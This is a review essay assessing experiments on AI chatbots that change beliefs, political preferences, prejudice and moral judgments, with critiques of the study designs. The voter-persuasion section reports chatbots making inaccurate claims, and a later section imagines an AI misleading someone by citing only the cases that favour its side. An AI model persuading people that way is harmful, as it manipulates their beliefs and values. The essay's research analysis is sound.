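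The AI also influenced how much money particular charities received, even though overall agreement stayed the same. A facilitator can evidently steer a decision without making the group more united, which makes the question of bias in the citizens' assembly more pressing. People liked the process anyway, so their approval is weak evidence that it helped them agree. These groups were dividing money in a live chat, while members of the mediator's groups never spoke to each other and voted on a text, so this result is not a failed replication of the mediator.

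*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes the same pattern as typical of recent work: facilitators rarely improve consensus, but people like them and may feel more included than they are. The paper cites only two studies for this, so the pattern may not hold for other designs.

AI facilitation looks more useful when a group has a correct answer to find. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups had to select the right candidate. Without AI, 15 of 46 groups succeeded (32.6%). One form of AI help was for individual members and another was for the group as a whole, and 26 of 46 groups succeeded with each (56.5%). The odds of success were 2.69 times as high with AI, but the uncertainty interval runs from 1.15 to 6.28, so the benefit could be small or very large.

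*Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* used an AI moderator on a larger scale, in deliberative polls in six middle-income countries. Participants gave their opinions before and after about ten hours of discussion. An automated platform ran their video calls in groups of 8 to 10. It managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet members to talk and stepped in when people were rude. Participants also read briefing material and questioned experts, and the control group had none of this. The polls can therefore show how the whole programme affected people's opinions, but not how much of the effect came from the AI moderator rather than the experts or the other participants.

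## From factual beliefs to moral attitudes and core values

Members of a mediated group can all endorse a statement on road safety and still disagree about how much freedom matters compared with safety. The debunking experiments are even less informative about such disagreements, because they measured belief in factual claims. Other researchers have tested whether AI conversations can change how people feel about a minority, which candidate they prefer and how they judge moral dilemmas.

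### Antisemitic theories and dislike of Jews

In January 2025, Rabb and colleagues asked 2,432 American adults about six antisemitic conspiracy theories, including the claims that Israeli operatives carried out the 11 September 2001 attacks and that the evidence for the Holocaust is unreliable or exaggerated. Half of the respondents (1,224) rated at least one theory above the midpoint of the scale and went on to the experiment.

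The researchers randomly assigned these believers to three groups. The first had a debunking conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones. The second discussed working from home with the same model. The third also discussed working from home, then read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous.

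Debunking lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the control conversation (95% confidence interval 10.5 to 15.7). That is close to the effect on theories about aliens or the Kennedy assassination, so a theory's link to religious or ethnic identity seems to give it little protection. Debunking lowered belief by 9.3 points more than the warning message did, so the warning alone lowered it by about 4 points, some of which may have been politeness. The rest of the effect required an argument.

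Participants also rated how favourably they viewed Jews, from 0 to 100. Debunking raised this rating by 0.95 points compared with the control conversation, which is indistinguishable from zero. But among the 266 people who started below 50, it rose by 7.3 points (3.5 to 11.2). Rabb and colleagues had planned in advance to check whether the effect depended on people's initial rating, so this is unlikely to be a chance result of testing many subgroups.

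These 266 were only about a fifth of the believers. Most people who thought, for example, that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events did not say they viewed Jews unfavourably. Some may have been hiding their dislike, while others may have had none for debunking to remove.

Rabb and colleagues conclude that antisemitic conspiracy theories help to cause prejudice, since debunking the theories reduced it. This is plausible, but the conversation could also have improved people's view of Jews directly, for instance by describing how such accusations had harmed Jews in the past. Belief fell less among the people who liked Jews least, much as the 2024 experiments found a smaller effect for theories that people considered extremely important. If prejudice fell only because belief did, favourability might be expected to rise most where belief fell most. However, people with low initial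 ratings also had more room to move up the scale.

About five weeks later, 896 people returned. Average belief in the debunking group had fallen from 82 to 67 during the experiment and was now 70. Belief in the control group had drifted down, so the gap between the groups had narrowed by more than three points. The researchers estimate that 49% of the change in belief remained, along with 53% of the change in favourability among those who had disliked Jews. They calculated these percentages from how well each person's immediate change predicted their later change. As in the follow-up after Charlie Kirk's death, ordinary noise in the ratings can make the two changes correlate, so the percentages are hard to interpret.

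Comparing the groups directly is more reliable, and it still showed lower belief in the debunking group, but no significant gain in favourability among the people who had disliked Jews. If those people dropped out at the same rate as everyone else, only about 65 remained in each group, too few to detect a gain of 3 or 4 points reliably. So it is unknown whether debunking reduces prejudice for more than a few minutes. Ynet's *Brief chat with AI significantly reduces belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* notes that the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, supported the study. A replication by a team without that connection would be useful.

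### Preferences between candidates

A voter's preference for a candidate depends on the voter's values, feelings about the candidate and beliefs about what the candidate would do. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tried to change these preferences in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in December 2025. They ran experiments during the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts vote on psychedelic drugs.

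In the American election experiment, more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* reports that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger, which may be because Americans had been hearing about Trump for years and an AI had less to add. According to one summary of the paper, about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

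Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that arguments based on facts worked better than discussion of the candidates' personalities. The AI was also more effective with people who had opposed its candidate than with existing supporters. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect passed the disclosure test, at least for the AI's general aim.

Some of the AI's claims were inaccurate, even though the researchers had told it to be truthful. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that an AI can spread errors unevenly because of gaps in what it "knows". If a model makes more errors when arguing for one side, instructing it to be honest will not make a contest between two such models fair.

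These results don't show that anyone's values changed. A Trump voter who cares most about the cost of living can move towards Harris after hearing about her plans for medicine prices, without changing that priority.

### Stories and prejudice

Political chatbots persuaded people best with facts, but efforts to reduce prejudice often rely on stories. In deep canvassing, a canvasser listens without judging, asks about the voter's experiences and tells a personal story in return. *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which these doorstep conversations reduced hostility towards transgender people for at least three months.

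In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to discuss either immigration or their smartphone preferences with an AI. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations and raised support for pro-immigration policies by 0.14, which are small effects. Five weeks later, in the middle of the 2024 election campaign, the difference in prejudice was still 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. That is about the size of the immediate effect if the ratings had a standard deviation of 20 to 25 points.

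In the transcripts, attitudes changed most when the AI asked about the participant's experience of immigration, the participant said they had none, and the AI then told an immigrant's story. Exchanges that only provided information did not predict change. This is weak evidence that the stories caused the change, because the researchers did not randomly assign them. A person who readily admits to knowing no immigrants may also be more willing to listen.

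The result seems to conflict with the large British experiments on policy issues, where telling the AI to use deep canvassing worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. In the immigration experiment, stories were the best predictor of changes in policy views as well, which suggests that the conflict doesn't arise because facts change opinions about policy while stories change feelings about people. The subject may matter more, since many of the British issues did not concern a group that people might dislike. To find out, researchers would have to assign some people to stories and others to facts within a single experiment on prejudice.

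Crabtree and colleagues combined deep canvassing with moral reframing, which had also done poorly in the British experiments. In November 2024, they gave American adults the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight a person places on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. GPT-4o then argued for transgender rights in terms of the person's strongest concern. With people who valued authority, for example, it cited the positions of medical associations. The researchers randomly assigned 2,877 people to either this conversation of about six exchanges or no conversation.

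People who had the conversation felt about 4 points out of 100 warmer towards transgender people than the others did. They also dropped out more often (12.2% against 1.5%), perhaps because the subject annoyed them, but the result held when the researchers adjusted for this. A week later, the difference in warmth had fallen to 1.7 points and was no longer statistically significant, and the increase in willingness to take supportive action had shrunk from 0.23 standard deviations to 0.04.

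The gains in warmth and willingness to act had faded after a week, but the effect on agreement with statements about equal rights was 0.09 standard deviations both at first and a week later. The later estimate was not significant because fewer than half of the participants had returned. Crabtree and colleagues conclude that the gains faded, but the data can't show whether this small change in agreement lasted.

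The experiment also can't show that the appeal to people's own values mattered, because nobody heard an argument that ignored their values. Among people who had the conversation, the change was larger when the AI's arguments matched their moral concerns more closely, but the researchers treat this as only suggestive.

Changing how people sort others into groups may not change what they are willing to do. In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026), 658 non-Latine White Americans talked with GPT-4o for five rounds. It described Latine immigrants to some participants as fellow Americans and to others as both Latine and American. Both descriptions made people see the groups as less separate. People who saw the groups this way were also more willing to help, but this is only a correlation, and the paper stresses the gap between seeing a group differently and acting differently.

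### Advice on moral dilemmas

Most of these studies of prejudice measured feelings and policy opinions. Moral dilemmas come closer to values, because people have to choose between things they care about. In the best-known examples, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch dilemma, a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the footbridge dilemma, the bystander can stop it by pushing someone off a bridge into its path.

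An early experiment from 2023, *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, relied on ChatGPT arguing sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one person to save five, depending on the wording of the question. Whichever advice people read influenced their judgments. However, the researchers analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who later correctly identified who had advised them and what the advice was. Excluding people based on what they remembered weakens the random assignment, because those who paid attention to the advice may also have been those it influenced.

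*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 participants in total. ChatGPT's advice influenced their decisions about as much as an expert's did, but decisions based on negative emotions were harder to influence. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 32% of participants reversed their judgment in the switch dilemma after reading an AI's counterargument, and 37% did in the footbridge dilemma. The difference was not significant. The researchers had expected fewer reversals in the footbridge dilemma, where people tend to have a strong emotional reaction to the idea of pushing someone.

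Few people have a settled view on runaway trolleys, so those who reverse their answer may have been close to undecided. Some would probably change their answer if someone just asked them again.

### Attempts to measure values

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) claim in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* to have changed values themselves. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated the immorality of eight actions from 1 to 9, including a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler and a manager promoting an underperforming relative. After each rating, they talked with an AI for five minutes. In four of the conversations, the AI tried to change their judgment of the action, and in the other four it chatted about neutral topics. When the AI argued for a stricter judgment, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and when it argued for leniency,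 the rating fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Both changes were still present two weeks later.

The design makes these changes hard to interpret. The AI argued for leniency if a person's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Regression to the mean would move the ratings in those same directions without any argument, and the change would not fade. The neutral conversations don't correct for this, because the main comparison combined cases with high and low first ratings, whose average stayed near the middle. Teng and colleagues say that a further analysis ruled out regression to the mean, but choosing the direction at random would have been simpler.

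Even if the AI did change people's judgments, it may not have changed their values. Someone who becomes more lenient about hitting a pupil with a ruler may care about children's welfare as much as before, but now think that the blow was light or that discipline would help the pupil. Judgments about how much punishment the person being judged deserved did not change consistently.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* used a better measure. Its participants judged 20 dilemmas in which someone could cause harm for some benefit. In half of them the benefit was large enough that a utilitarian would accept the harm, while in the other half it was too small for either a utilitarian or a deontologist to do so. The method then calculates two scores from how often a person rejects the harmful act:

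- U = share rejected when the benefit is small − share rejected when it is large
- D = share rejected when the benefit is large / (1 − U)

The utilitarian score, U, measures how much a person's judgments depend on the benefit, while the deontological score, D, estimates how often they reject harm when the benefit doesn't determine their judgment. Someone who rejects 90% of the acts with a small benefit and 50% of those with a large one has a U of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a D of 0.5 / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.83.

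In a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, 274 Americans discussed the dilemmas with a deontological chatbot, discussed them with a utilitarian one, or answered alone. The deontological chatbot raised people's deontological score by 0.77 standard deviations and lowered their utilitarian score by 0.75, while the utilitarian chatbot raised the utilitarian score by 0.67. These effects are several times as large as those found for prejudice. But participants exchanged more than 50 messages with the chatbot on average and then judged the same dilemmas they had discussed, so many may have simply accepted its advice on each one.

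The scores can also change when a person's values do not. Suppose the deontological chatbot convinced the person in the example that the promised benefits were unlikely. They might then reject 70% of the acts with a large benefit. Their U would fall to 0.2 and their D would rise to about 0.88, even though they cared about consequences as much as before. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that people may reject an act because the outcome seems uncertain or unrealistic.

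Participants next rated 11 proposed laws that the chatbots had not mentioned, including abortion rights, gun restrictions, the death penalty, compulsory vaccination and compulsory organ donation. The researchers report that the deontological chatbot, by raising participants' deontological scores, reduced their willingness to vote for each of the 11. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect on any of them.

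These figures come from a mediation analysis, which multiplies the chatbot's effect on the score by the score's association with opposing the law. The result can be significant even if the group that used the chatbot opposed the laws no more than the group that answered alone. A difference between the groups would be good evidence of a deeper change, because nobody had discussed these laws. The opposition also extended to laws favoured by the left and by the right, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to a reluctance to take morally risky action. Such reluctance is different from a new commitment to a moral rule. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* cites work that treats a general preference for inaction as a separate influence on how people judge dilemmas.

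Very few experiments measure core values directly. None published by early October 2026 appears to have asked people to rank values such as freedom, equality and security, or to complete the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, both before and after a conversation with an AI. Crabtree and colleagues gave people the questionnaire before the conversation but did not include it among the outcomes they measured afterwards.

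### When correcting facts changes a moral conclusion

Whether debunking results carry over to values has not been measured directly, so any estimate depends mostly on what moral disagreements are about. Many moral conclusions combine a value with a factual belief. For example, a person may support long prison sentences because they want fewer victims of crime and believe that long sentences deter criminals. If they learn that long sentences do little to deter crime, their own values give them a reason to change their mind.

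Dislike of a group can also rest on mistaken beliefs. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) starts from the idea that Democrats and Republicans have exaggerated pictures of each other, so an AI that accurately portrays a typical member of the other party should reduce hostility without arguing for that party. If many moral disputes depend on mistakes like these, the methods that work on conspiracy theories should work on those disputes too.

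This argument assumes that people hold the moral view because of the factual belief. But sometimes a person already wants long prison sentences and adopts the belief about deterrence to justify them. If they lose that justification, they can look for another, such as the idea that criminals deserve to suffer. Similarly, in the antisemitism experiment, participants came to believe the theories less, but their attitudes towards Jews barely changed on average.

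A deeper objection comes from David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that facts alone cannot establish what people ought to do. Suppose two people agree on exactly how much private schools widen the gap between rich and poor children. One would ban the schools because equality matters more to them, while the other thinks parents should be free to choose even if the gap grows. Neither has made a factual mistake that an AI could correct.

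Compulsory vaccination can involve either kind of disagreement. Suppose a country with 10 million unvaccinated adults considers requiring them to be vaccinated against a dangerous flu. Ana opposes the law because she believes the vaccine kills one person in 10,000, or 1,000 people, and does nothing to stop the disease. An AI shows her good evidence that the vaccine kills one person in a million, or 10 people, and that the law would prevent 2,000 deaths. Ana now supports the law because her estimate of the deaths has changed. She wanted fewer people to die all along.

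Ben accepts all of these figures and still opposes the law, because he thinks no government should inject people against their will, however many lives that would save. Further evidence about the vaccine's safety is irrelevant to his objection. To change his mind, the AI would have to give him a reason to care less about bodily freedom or more about the people who would die.

Most opponents are probably somewhere between the two. They would accept compulsion to stop a plague but not a cold, so their position depends on both the facts and how they weigh their values. Facts can therefore change their views a lot without settling the dispute. Nobody knows how common each kind of disagreement is, because the experiments on political opinions recorded people's final views but not what those views depended on.

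### Telling a changed value from a changed belief

Carla is one of these people in between. Before talking to an AI, she thinks the law would prevent 100 deaths, and she would support it only if it prevented at least 1,000. Afterwards she supports it. Two quite different changes could explain this:

| | Deaths she thinks the law would prevent | Deaths it must prevent for her to support it | Supports the law? |
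|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 100 | 1,000 | No |
| After, if her belief changed | 2,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| After, if her values changed | 100 | 50 | Yes |

An ordinary survey question about compulsory vaccination would give the same result whether the AI had changed a person's factual belief or their values. To tell these apart, researchers could ask people to estimate the number of deaths, then show them a series of imaginary, equally intrusive laws with fixed consequences. One law would prevent 50 deaths, another 500 and another 5,000. The number at which a person starts to support the law indicates how they weigh lives against bodily freedom. If only their estimate changes, the AI has changed a belief, but a change in values is more likely if only this threshold moves.

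Researchers could then randomly assign people to a conversation limited to facts about the vaccine, a conversation about freedom and the duty to protect others, or an unrelated conversation. They could also ask about other laws that raise the same conflict. People who now give bodily freedom less weight should support quarantines and compulsory organ donation more, both on Lyu and colleagues' list, but learning only that a vaccine is safe gives no reason to change one's mind about either.

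Participants might not accept the stated consequences. Someone who reads that a law would prevent 500 deaths may assume that the government has inflated the number, or that a state with the power to compel vaccination will later compel other things. Both are beliefs about consequences, but if a conversation weakened them, the effect would look like a change in values. Researchers would have to ask people what they had expected to happen, and even then they might miss some of these beliefs.

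### Rational reasons to change a value

Even if a value isn't a factual claim, people can revise it for good reasons, not only because of charm or pressure. One such reason is discovering that it conflicts with another of their values. Ben may believe that no government should control a person's body, and also that a government may conscript young men to defend the country. If an AI points this out, he has to find a relevant difference between the two cases or give up part of what he believes. John Rawls called the goal of this process reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles fit their judgments about particular cases.

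Ben could make his views consistent by either accepting compulsory vaccination or opposing conscription. An AI trying to persuade him to accept compulsory vaccination could mention only the cases that favour it. Everything it said about his inconsistency would be true, but the selection would mislead him about what to value, just as selected facts can mislead people about what is true. An AI that helped him reason well would also raise the cases that favour his original view.

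A person may also find that something they thought they valued for its own sake mattered to them mainly because of what it led to. Suppose someone thinks of obedience to authority as a core value and then imagines a society that is just as safe and orderly without it. If they feel nothing is missing, they had valued order, and they may have been wrong about how much order depends on obedience. Evidence about how such societies work would then be relevant. This makes Ana's case harder to tell apart from Ben's, because people don't always know which of their values are basic.

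Learning what an experience is like for someone else can also be a reason to change one's attitude. A person who has never faced discrimination may know that it happens and still underestimate how bad it is. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) describes field experiments by Kalla and Broockman in which volunteer canvassers told voters about the experiences of unauthorized immigrants and asked some of the voters to imagine how they would feel in a similar situation. Prejudice fell by about the same amount whether or not the canvassers made this request. Voters who weren't asked may have imagined the experience anyway, or the information in the story may have been enough.

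A story can help someone understand how bad an experience is but not how common it is, so a reasonable listener should care whether the story is typical. An AI has no experience of being an immigrant, and it may invent a story unless someone supplies a real one. Researchers could tell some people that a story is typical, others that it is true but very unusual, and others that an AI made it up. If prejudice fell equally in all three groups, people would be responding to the story's vividness and paying little attention to what it showed about immigrants in general.

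Another approach is to have people make the other side's case themselves. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compared conversations in which people argued for their own position with ones in which they argued against it. Arguing for their own side seemed to soften people's attitudes towards opponents immediately. Arguing against it may have made them better at taking an opponent's perspective later, but the follow-up was small and exploratory, and the paper calls for a larger one. People who write the opposing arguments themselves rely less on an AI to choose what they hear, but they can still make a poor case for a view they don't understand.
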